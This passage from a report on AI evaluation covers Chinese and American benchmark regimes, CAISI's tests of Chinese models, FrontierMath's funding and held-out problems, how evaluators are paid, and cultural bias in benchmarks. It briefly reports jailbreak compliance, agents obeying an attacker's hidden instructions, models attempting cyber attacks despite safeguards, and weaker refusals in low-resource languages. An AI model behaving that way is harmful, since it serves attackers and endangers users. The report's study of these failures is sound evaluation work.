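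C-Eval covers Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, which Chinese students have to study, in place of MMLU's US history and foreign policy. CMMLU includes Chinese driving rules and food culture, and many of its answers are right only in China. The C-Eval team preferred mock exams and local papers to the famous national exams because developers were more likely to have trained on the national ones. It also kept the answers to its test questions secret, so developers had to submit their models' answers for scoring.

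Like AI Singapore with SEA-HELM, the Chinese teams controlled the framework but kept much of an American design, including multiple-choice questions that are unlike what people ask chatbots. As with KMMLU and MILU, writing the test locally did not put local models ahead. In the first C-Eval results, GPT-4 was the only model to average more than 60 per cent.

### What the Chinese regulator tests for

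Chinese safety testing draws much less on American models, at least where the law requires testing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess their own services, and Singer and colleagues say that these assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots, exerts much of its influence through a standards committee called TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

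In February 2024 the committee issued a document, TC260-003, that turned the rules into a test. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and heroes, so to pass, a model has to give acceptable answers about China rather than avoid the subject.

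MLCommons, the American consortium that wrote most of the prompts for the Network's ten-language test, uses 12 categories of harm in its own safety benchmark, AILuminate. Both AILuminate and the Chinese list of 31 risks cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The Chinese list opens with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the national image. AILuminate does not score these violations, but it has a category for weapons of mass destruction, which the Chinese list lacks.

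Chinese researchers do test for such weapons outside the regulator's scheme. SALAD-Bench, for example, covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats as well as cyber attacks and manipulation. It reuses American material, including questions Anthropic collected to attack its own models. Chinese research on catastrophic risk therefore shares many ideas and some data with American research, unlike the political tests, which are Chinese in origin.

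The same answers can help a model pass one government's test and fail the other's. CAISI scores models on how often they agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. A model that scored zero in Chinese might have trouble passing the TC260 test. CAISI's measure is useful to a company that wants a chatbot to describe Taiwan accurately, but it covers only one government's talking points, so it cannot show whether a model repeats another government's.

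### American tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so the US government can test them without asking their developers. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The table shows what CAISI reported between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Chinese model | Published | Capabilities | Safety and security |
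|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier | Not covered |
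| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Well below the leading models at cyber attacks, but above GLM-5.2 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards.

The claim that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind comes from a statistical method borrowed from school exams (CAISI, 2026). Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5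 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI compared V4 with Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. V4 did slightly better on four of them, three in maths and one in science. It was 14 to 17 points behind on three others: hacking puzzles, a private programming test called PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2, a mostly secret test of abstract reasoning.

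CAISI weights its five subjects equally, so ARC-AGI-2 alone counts as much as the three maths tests together. This is defensible, because both models score above 90 per cent in maths and those tests can no longer separate them. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, so a Chinese critic has to trust the American government about a test on which the Chinese model did badly. CAISI had a similar problem with DeepSeek, which might have chosen benchmarks that favoured its own model.

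### A national evaluator and a rival's product

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced its first DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's own announcement described the work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. Because of its mandate and because it answers to Lutnick, CAISI does not meet the political part of that standard, whatever the quality of its work.

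CAISI's results have not always suited its minister, however. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. CAISI ran the maths tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

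The security findings changed too. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack, but attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it succeeded sooner than such attacks did against closed American models.

The comparison of safeguards is the weakest part of the GLM report. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers add. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters and did not test Z.ai's online service, which it says might have given different results. This is the right comparison for an American company that plans to download GLM, but it is not a fair test of Z.ai's chatbot. Comparing GLM with OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, would have shown how much of the gap came from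 the filters.

Speed is another problem. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, before the planned release of the weights. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any task, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes acknowledged a wide margin of error.

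The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, has asked the Commerce Department to shorten the wait further by publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The editors of the Chinese publication *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the think tank's report. In their introduction, which also appears in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), they wrote that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state into suppressing China. They were not writing about CAISI, but a three-day deadline would make the charge harder for CAISI to answer, because it would leave little time to check a surprising result.

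American politicians do not always follow the measurements. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or winning. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee in November 2026 attributed the spread of Chinese models in America partly to their "near-frontier performance". It also warned that these models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That possibility is a good reason to look for backdoors, but it is not evidence that a particular model has one.

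CAISI may not publish the next comparison. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and had published no new reports. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. CAISSI still develops tests with Scale AI, a company that also sells evaluation services to businesses. Their first joint benchmark has 600 chemistry questions, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

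### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations test American models as well, but have presented the results differently. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of danger, including cyber attacks, deception, and help with biological and chemical weapons. For each, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, though several crossed yellow ones. Concordia AI, which wrote the underlying framework with the laboratory, has since started a platform that monitors similar risks in models from several countries.

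CAISI's headline findings are mostly about how far China is behind. The Shanghai report assesses whether any model, from any country, has become too dangerous, which is more useful for safety. But the laboratory that produced it also trains models, so it has an interest in finding that none has, and it set the thresholds for danger itself.

American evaluators also have much better access to models than Chinese evaluators do. China's developers have made their models easy for foreigners to inspect, so CAISI can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines. American developers have also given CAISI versions of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the outer filters switched off. A Chinese evaluator can download gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so it has no authorised way to test the best closed American models, let alone without their filters.

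### What Washington and Beijing can still control

China needs very little from the United States to test Chinese models. Its evaluators have local models, public funding and questions in their own language. The American government can still make the work more expensive. In March 2025 it put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. Tighter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries have reportedly delayed Z.ai's new models, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But running a test takes far fewer chips than training a model, so these controls hurt developers more than evaluators.

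Whether Chinese models are independent of American ones is disputed. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models by training on their outputs, The Korea Times reported. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on this method. If the agencies are right, some of China's progress depends on American models that Chinese evaluators cannot properly examine.

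China's testing system is much further from being independent of the Chinese state. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and Tsinghua University says CnAISDA exists partly to implement a government initiative on AI governance. The state can also give CnAISDA's work to another body. Geopolitechs expects WAIO, a new international organisation that China has promoted, to take over CnAISDA's role abroad.

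Chinese experts can still speak publicly about some dangers. Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who helped to build CnAISDA, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. A Chinese laboratory can probably publish evidence that a Chinese model gives instructions for making nerve gas. Publishing evidence that the same model misleads people about the Party would be far harder, because the regulator's own test rewards some of the answers such a study would count as wrong.

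## FrontierMath and the question of who pays evaluators

Most Chinese evaluators depend on state funding. Private evaluators elsewhere need other funders, and the customers with the most to spend are the companies they test. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI, built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. It did not name OpenAI as the sponsor when it announced the benchmark.

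### What OpenAI paid for

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written new problems for it and kept them unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers from the internet. At first, models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model, demonstrated in December, solved just over 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at the same time, in a line of thanks added to its paper.

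The terms became public in January, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticised the secrecy. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finishing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore have stopped a national institute from repeating the test.

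Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email their problems. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

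Epoch's accounts of the contract differ slightly. In a reply to the forum post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing who was paying and that OpenAI could see much of the data. Epoch later said the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it, and Besiroglu says it did tell some mathematicians that much. If it had told all of them, they could at least have asked, before agreeing to help, what the company would receive.

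Epoch had approached several other possible funders first, and a test like this is expensive. One forum commenter roughly guessed from Epoch's job advertisements that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Another commenter objected only to the concealment, not to the money or OpenAI's access. That view seems too forgiving about the access, which gave one company a private copy of a test that its rivals also had to take.

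### How a held-out set works

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o3. A contributor pointed out that even a written promise would be hard to check.

A company can also inflate its score without training on the questions. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a model, each with a one-in-four chance of solving any given problem, and scores each version on 237 problems. The luckiest version will probably score about 30 per cent. The company releases that version and announces the score in good faith. On problems not used to choose it, the same version would score about 25 per cent.

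A held-out set is a group of problems whose solutions, and sometimes questions, the evaluator keeps private. The evaluator compares the model's score on these problems with its score on the rest. A company without the solutions cannot easily use the problems to choose between versions of its model, though it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

The set was not ready in time to check o3's score of 25 per cent. In January 2025 Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified the score, although he personally believed it. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's own tests of o3, which may have used a different set of 180 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

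Epoch has since used held-out problems to test several OpenAI models. FrontierMath now has a main set, called Tiers 1–3, and a small set of research-level problems, called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had before the 2026 corrections. OpenAI had all 290 private questions in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20.

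| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. For the main set, this is mostly because Epoch held out only 53 problems. With so few, luck could easily move a score by six or seven points, so the comparison cannot distinguish a real ten-point advantage from chance, let alone the five-point inflation in the example above.

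Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, meaning that the model did not do better on problems OpenAI had seen. But both models did much better on the held-out problems, which suggests that these were easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide an unfair advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen.

Testing a rival's model would help. Suppose a Google model solves 10 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and 50 per cent of the held-out ones, while an OpenAI model solves 25 per cent of the first set and 50 per cent of the second. OpenAI's lead on the problems it has would look suspicious, because the two models are level on the problems that neither company has seen. Epoch can make this comparison because its contract lets it test anyone's models.

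Even with a held-out set, OpenAI has exclusive access to most of FrontierMath. It can score its experiments on those problems as often as it likes, while Google has to ask Epoch. Some forum users thought this was the worst part of the affair, because contributors who had hoped to warn of dangerous progress had instead given one company a target.

Held-out questions also don't stay secret for ever, because the evaluator has to send them to the model. After technical problems with the API, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, and so sent OpenAI's servers the 20 questions it had been keeping from the company. OpenAI might not keep or read such queries, but Epoch can't verify that.

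### The corrected problems

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch changed 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together these were 42 per cent of the original 350. The scores in the table come from the uncorrected version, which is another reason not to rely on small gaps between them.

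The old mistakes in Epoch's answer key may at least help detect leaks. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or had access to the key. Epoch could check whether OpenAI's models give these wrong answers more often than other companies' models do.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected set. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists OpenAI as a partner in a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, without describing its role. If OpenAI helped to decide which answers were wrong, outside mathematicians should review those decisions, because the benchmark is used to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, which means the model missed one of the 43 problems.

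Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to own. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, paid for the pilot. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises to offer it on uniform terms and never exclusively. OpenAI is again among the partners, but it no longer has a privileged position. This design limits the benchmark to problems whose solutions a program can check.

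### Five ways to pay

| Source of money | Who can end it | What the evaluator might avoid saying |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee or commission | The developer | That a regular customer's model is unsafe |
| Developer's free credits | The developer, at the next application | Anything that needs tests the developer would dislike |
| Philanthropy | The foundation, usually when a grant ends | That the foundation's main worry is exaggerated |
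| Taxation | The government or parliament | That a national company or an ally's product is dangerous |
| Levy on developers, distributed by an intermediary | Parliament can end the levy, and the intermediary can drop an evaluator | That the intermediary has chosen poor standards |

A developer that commissions a benchmark can gain ownership of the problems as well as influence over the findings. OpenAI got ownership of the problems in both FrontierMath and IndQA. Researchers who receive free credits, as those behind the African benchmarks did, usually keep ownership.

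Epoch now depends much more on philanthropy than on OpenAI. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 and has given about $48 million since 2022. That is more than 90% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount, so losing Coefficient Giving could damage Epoch more than losing OpenAI. Like the Hewlett Foundation, Coefficient Giving does not sell AI models. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success.

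Public money protects an evaluator from developers' displeasure, and it pays for the large staff at Britain's institute. But a government that wants to attract AI companies has its own reasons to dislike bad news, and evaluators have no guarantee of funding beyond the current budget.

Kalkar and colleagues consider paying qualified evaluators from a shared fund to avoid depending on either the tested company or the taxpayer. Suppose three developers have yearly AI service sales of $600 million, $300 million and $100 million in a medium-sized country. A levy of 0.2 per cent would raise $1.2 million, $600,000 and $200,000 from them, or $2 million in all. After spending a tenth of that on administration, the fund could pay for nine evaluations at $200,000 each.

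Suppose an evaluator reports a serious fault in the largest company's model. If the company had hired the evaluator itself, it could give next year's work to someone more lenient. Under the levy, it would still owe $1.2 million, and the fund would choose who did the tests. The company might try to influence the fund instead, so developers should not control the fund's board.

The fund would still be vulnerable if the largest company left the country. Its income would drop to $800,000, enough for three evaluations after administrative costs. Parliament could fix the fund's budget in advance and divide it between the two remaining companies, but each would then pay two and a half times as much because a competitor had left. A reserve worth a year's spending would be easier to justify.

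### American laws on independent verification

American legislators have concentrated on who may evaluate models. Many of them favour *independent verification organisations*, licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Before the 2026 laws, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended third-party evaluation and "safe harbours", which protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures since then.

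| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for evaluators |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Lets a state commission study whether such organisations would work |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers' catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028 |
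| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Would require an assessment of large frontier developers every six months |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate evaluators |

California's law does not make any developer hire a designated evaluator. Illinois's law does require audits, which will give auditors steady work but won't make them independent if developers choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. One of the paper's many contributors, Jaime Sevilla, is from Epoch, which was late to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

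Most of these measures concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus leaves out everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. They also argue that a finding should not automatically apply to other countries or users. If they are right, an audit in Illinois would be useful evidence for a Kenyan regulator but could not replace a test in Kiswahili.

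### Evaluators inside the companies

Under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, who would have access to models before release. Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

Embedding evaluators inside companies could solve several problems for outside testers. An embedded evaluator can see the company's internal tests, question staff and examine models it never plans to sell. However, besides the disputes over what these evaluators may publish, Kalkar and colleagues report concerns that limited time and information will weaken the work. They also warn that embedding may make it normal to evaluate companies on the companies' own terms.

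The companies have some good reasons to want control over publication. An embedded evaluator may learn trade secrets or discover a security hole that criminals could use. But a company could use the same power to suppress an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The public could then read a redacted report, while directors and, in some cases, regulators received the full one. Publication would also need a deadline, since a company can make a report harmless by delaying it until the next model comes out.

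Neither promise determines who pays the evaluator. If the developer pays and can also end the placement, an embedded evaluator is in a weaker position than Epoch was, because Epoch could at least test other companies' models and publish the results without OpenAI's permission.

### Evaluators outside America and Britain

A January 2026 survey found that all the specialised third-party evaluators it counted were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The result depends partly on what counts as specialised, since SaferAI in Paris works on the EU's tests for weapons risks. But it means developers who need an outside evaluator will mostly look in those two countries. If a levy funded only evaluators with a record of frontier work, most of the money would go there too, even if a government in Asia or Africa collected it.

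Embedding evaluators in AI companies would probably strengthen this pattern. The evaluators would have to work closely with companies that are mostly in California. The US government could also keep foreigners out, as its June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models showed. An institute in Seoul or Nairobi would then depend on whatever the embedded evaluators were free to publish.

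Levies also raise little in small markets. If AI companies sold services worth $50 million a year in a country, a levy of 0.2 per cent would raise $100,000. That might pay for one specialist, or for about 16 repeats of the AfroBench tests in African languages, but it would pay for few runs of newer benchmarks. Epoch AI allows each model up to $300 per problem in its tests on unsolved mathematics problems, so testing a single model on a hundred problems could cost $30,000. Ten such countries could raise $1 million by pooling their levies, but they would have to agree on whose languages and risks to test first.

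A levy could also make companies less willing to serve a small country, or lead them to raise prices there. The risk is much smaller for the EU because its market is so large, and it already charges the biggest online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. It could reserve part of a similar levy on AI developers for new evaluators in member states that have none, and pay for their training before expecting them to compete with METR.

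Until such funds exist, some institutes will have to accept developers' money or do without. They could still insist on better terms than Epoch got. The contract should let them name the sponsor before anyone writes a question, keep ownership of the questions and answers, and publish without permission, and it should give every developer the same access. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" with OpenAI, but Epoch had other donors and a product that OpenAI wanted. A new institute with only one possible sponsor would find it much more difficult to refuse that sponsor's terms.

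## What is measured when few institutions write the tests

Even a well-funded institute with a cooperative developer needs tests, and it will usually start with existing ones. A small number of institutions wrote most of the well-known tests, so their decisions about subjects, languages and harms affect what evaluators in other countries measure.

### Counting the authors

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) examines who writes benchmarks and who builds models. It combines the company Evidently AI's public registry of 248 benchmarks, as of June 2025, with a public Stanford catalogue of 418 models. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks.

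The same three countries built about 87 per cent of the models whose home country the catalogue records. The rest of the world has, if anything, a slightly larger share of the tests than of the models. Cebrian and colleagues argue that model building has spread out while influence over benchmarks has stayed concentrated, which holds for organisations but not for countries. The most productive developer made about 17 per cent of the models, while the leading institution held about 31 per cent of what they call benchmark authority.

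They calculate a benchmark's authority as

a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 log(1 + stars)

where stars are the bookmarks that programmers give a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They divide the result equally among the institutions whose researchers wrote the benchmark. An institution's authority is the sum of its shares.

Suppose researchers from Nairobi, Stanford, Google and Microsoft write a Swahili reading test that collects 999 citations and 9,999 stars. With base-10 logarithms, its authority is 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, so each of the four institutions gets 1. A different base would scale every score equally and leave the shares unchanged. Nairobi gets as much as Stanford, even if Stanford chose the scoring rules and Nairobi only translated.

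The logarithm also shrinks the difference between famous and obscure tests. A benchmark with 99,999 citations and no stars has an authority of 5, the same as the total for five benchmarks with nine citations each and no stars. The measure therefore probably understates the influence of the few tests that developers use to advertise their models, such as MMLU.

Cebrian and colleagues summarise the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every institution has the same authority and close to 1 if one institution has nearly all of it. The coefficient is the average difference between all pairs of institutions, divided by twice the average authority. If one institution has 16 points and four others have 1 each, the average difference over all 25 pairings (counting both directions, and each institution with itself) is 4.8. The average authority is 4, so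 the Gini coefficient is 4.8 / 8 = 0.6. They report a coefficient of about 0.89 for the 424 institutions in their study.

That figure is uncertain, because a chart in the paper gives almost the same number, 0.889, for countries, and a table of robustness checks starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.675. The 31 per cent share is also doubtful, because it alone would add 0.096 to the sum of squared institutional shares, which the paper puts at 0.042. If that sum is right, no institution could hold more than about 20 per cent. Even a Gini coefficient of 0.675, though, is higher than in the example with one large institution and four small ones.

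Cebrian and colleagues warn that the data favour well-documented projects that put English first. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to infer each author's affiliation from the paper's title and year, and it will have made some mistakes. Google is the best-connected institution in their results, and its charity, Google.org, paid for part of the study, though they say the funders had no role in it.

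Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* and found 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contained benchmarks in languages other than English. China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States together accounted for at least 40 per cent of them, compared with the 83 per cent that three countries hold in the smaller registry. People in many countries write tests, but few of those tests become well known abroad.

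### What the popular questions are about

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) analyses the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and the questions in 20 of those benchmarks. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were only in English. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle helped write 13 of the papers, and researchers at the University of Washington, also in Seattle, helped write eight.

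The team used software to find the people, places and events in the questions and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56 per cent of the places were in the United States and 9 per cent in the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA the shares were 31 and 15 per cent, and the next largest were Brazil and Japan with 4 per cent each. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks that mentioned religion often enough to count. The questions in DROP, a reading test, are about history articles and reports of American football games.

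Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the authors' nationality caused the bias, because the papers include too little information about who did the work. Of the 29 papers on benchmarks that involved human annotators, 17 included no demographic information about them, such as their country or education. Another likely cause is the use of Wikipedia, which supplied the material for most of the encyclopedic benchmarks. A team in Seoul or Lagos that built a test from the English edition would probably reproduce much of the same bias.

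The Network used a translated version of MMLU in its pilot. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024), 200 annotators examined 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects, with at least three people judging each question. The annotators found that 28 per cent of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the questions labelled with a single culture, 86.5 per cent were labelled Western and 1.1 per cent African. Of those labelled with a single region, 64.5 per cent concerned North America and 20.4 per cent Europe.

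About 28 per cent of the test's questions need knowledge of a particular culture or region. The paper's introduction describes all of these as questions about Western cultures, but the shares of the labels suggest that the Western part is about 24 per cent of the whole test. Questions that depend on culture or place make up 68 per cent of the humanities section, compared with about 3 per cent of science, technology and mathematics. A country could translate the physics questions with little loss, but a translated law section would mostly test knowledge of American law.

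Singh and colleagues also found that the choice of questions affected how 14 models ranked. Compared with the ranking on the full sample, the culture-bound questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language and the other questions 3.4. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the other questions make up 72 per cent of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full-sample ranking. The culture-bound set is also smaller, so chance affects its ranking more.

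Biased questions can influence how developers improve their models. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that unrepresentative benchmarks reward biased models, and point out that an average can hide weakness in the less common subjects. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions are about the West, and a model answers 95 per cent of those correctly but only 50 per cent of the rest. Its score is 90.5. Raising the first figure to 97 would add 1.8 points, while raising the second to 65 would add 1.5, so the developer would gain more from a small improvement for Western users than from a large one for everybody else.

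Adding questions about other countries does not satisfy every critic. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audits 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, and rates 305 of them, or 7.1 per cent, as strongly unresponsive to culture. One of the worst-rated questions asks when Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry, a former president of Pakistan, became Speaker of the National Assembly. The audit marks this question down because the answer comes from English-language archives, only one year counts as correct, and oral knowledge cannot supply it. This seems too strict, since people in Pakistan also want correct dates. Even by these criteria, 54.8 per cent of the questions got the best possible rating.

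### Safety in languages that few researchers test

Safety research covers fewer languages than research on general ability. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed open datasets for testing and improving safety and found that English already dominated them. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 safety publications found that the gap between English and other languages was widening, and that even major languages other than English got very little attention.

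The languages with the least digital text have the fewest studies. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 relevant papers from about 1,500. They report that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

Most of the recent evidence suggests that models behave less safely in low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model that declines harmful requests in English may comply with them in a low-resource language. *MPO* (2025) reports that three open-weight models, tested in six languages, were less safe in the lower-resource ones. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe research in which training a model on harmless material in a new language weakened its safeguards. This matters to anyone who adapts an American or Chinese model for local use, as AI Singapore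 does.

The size of the gap is less certain. The *MPO* test used only 100 questions, which Google's software had translated from English. In the Network's February 2025 test, most languages scored only slightly below English, and some scored above it on privacy. The gap probably depends a good deal on the model, the language and the kind of harm.

Translated questions can also miss the dangers that matter most locally. They test whether a refusal learned in English carries over to Hausa, but not whether the model recognises a danger that no English speaker has written about. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of Hausa by Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in which one of OpenAI's open-weight models presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translated American test is unlikely to have mentioned those products.

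The usual scoring may also miss such answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises multilingual benchmarks for reducing safety to whether the model refuses. Suppose a mother writes that she has replaced her child's malaria tablets with a herb, and asks how often to give it. A test that looks for refusals has nothing to score because she has not asked for anything forbidden, but a model that simply suggests a dose has accepted a dangerous belief. Poor grammar in a weakly supported language can also look like a safety failure, according to the paper.

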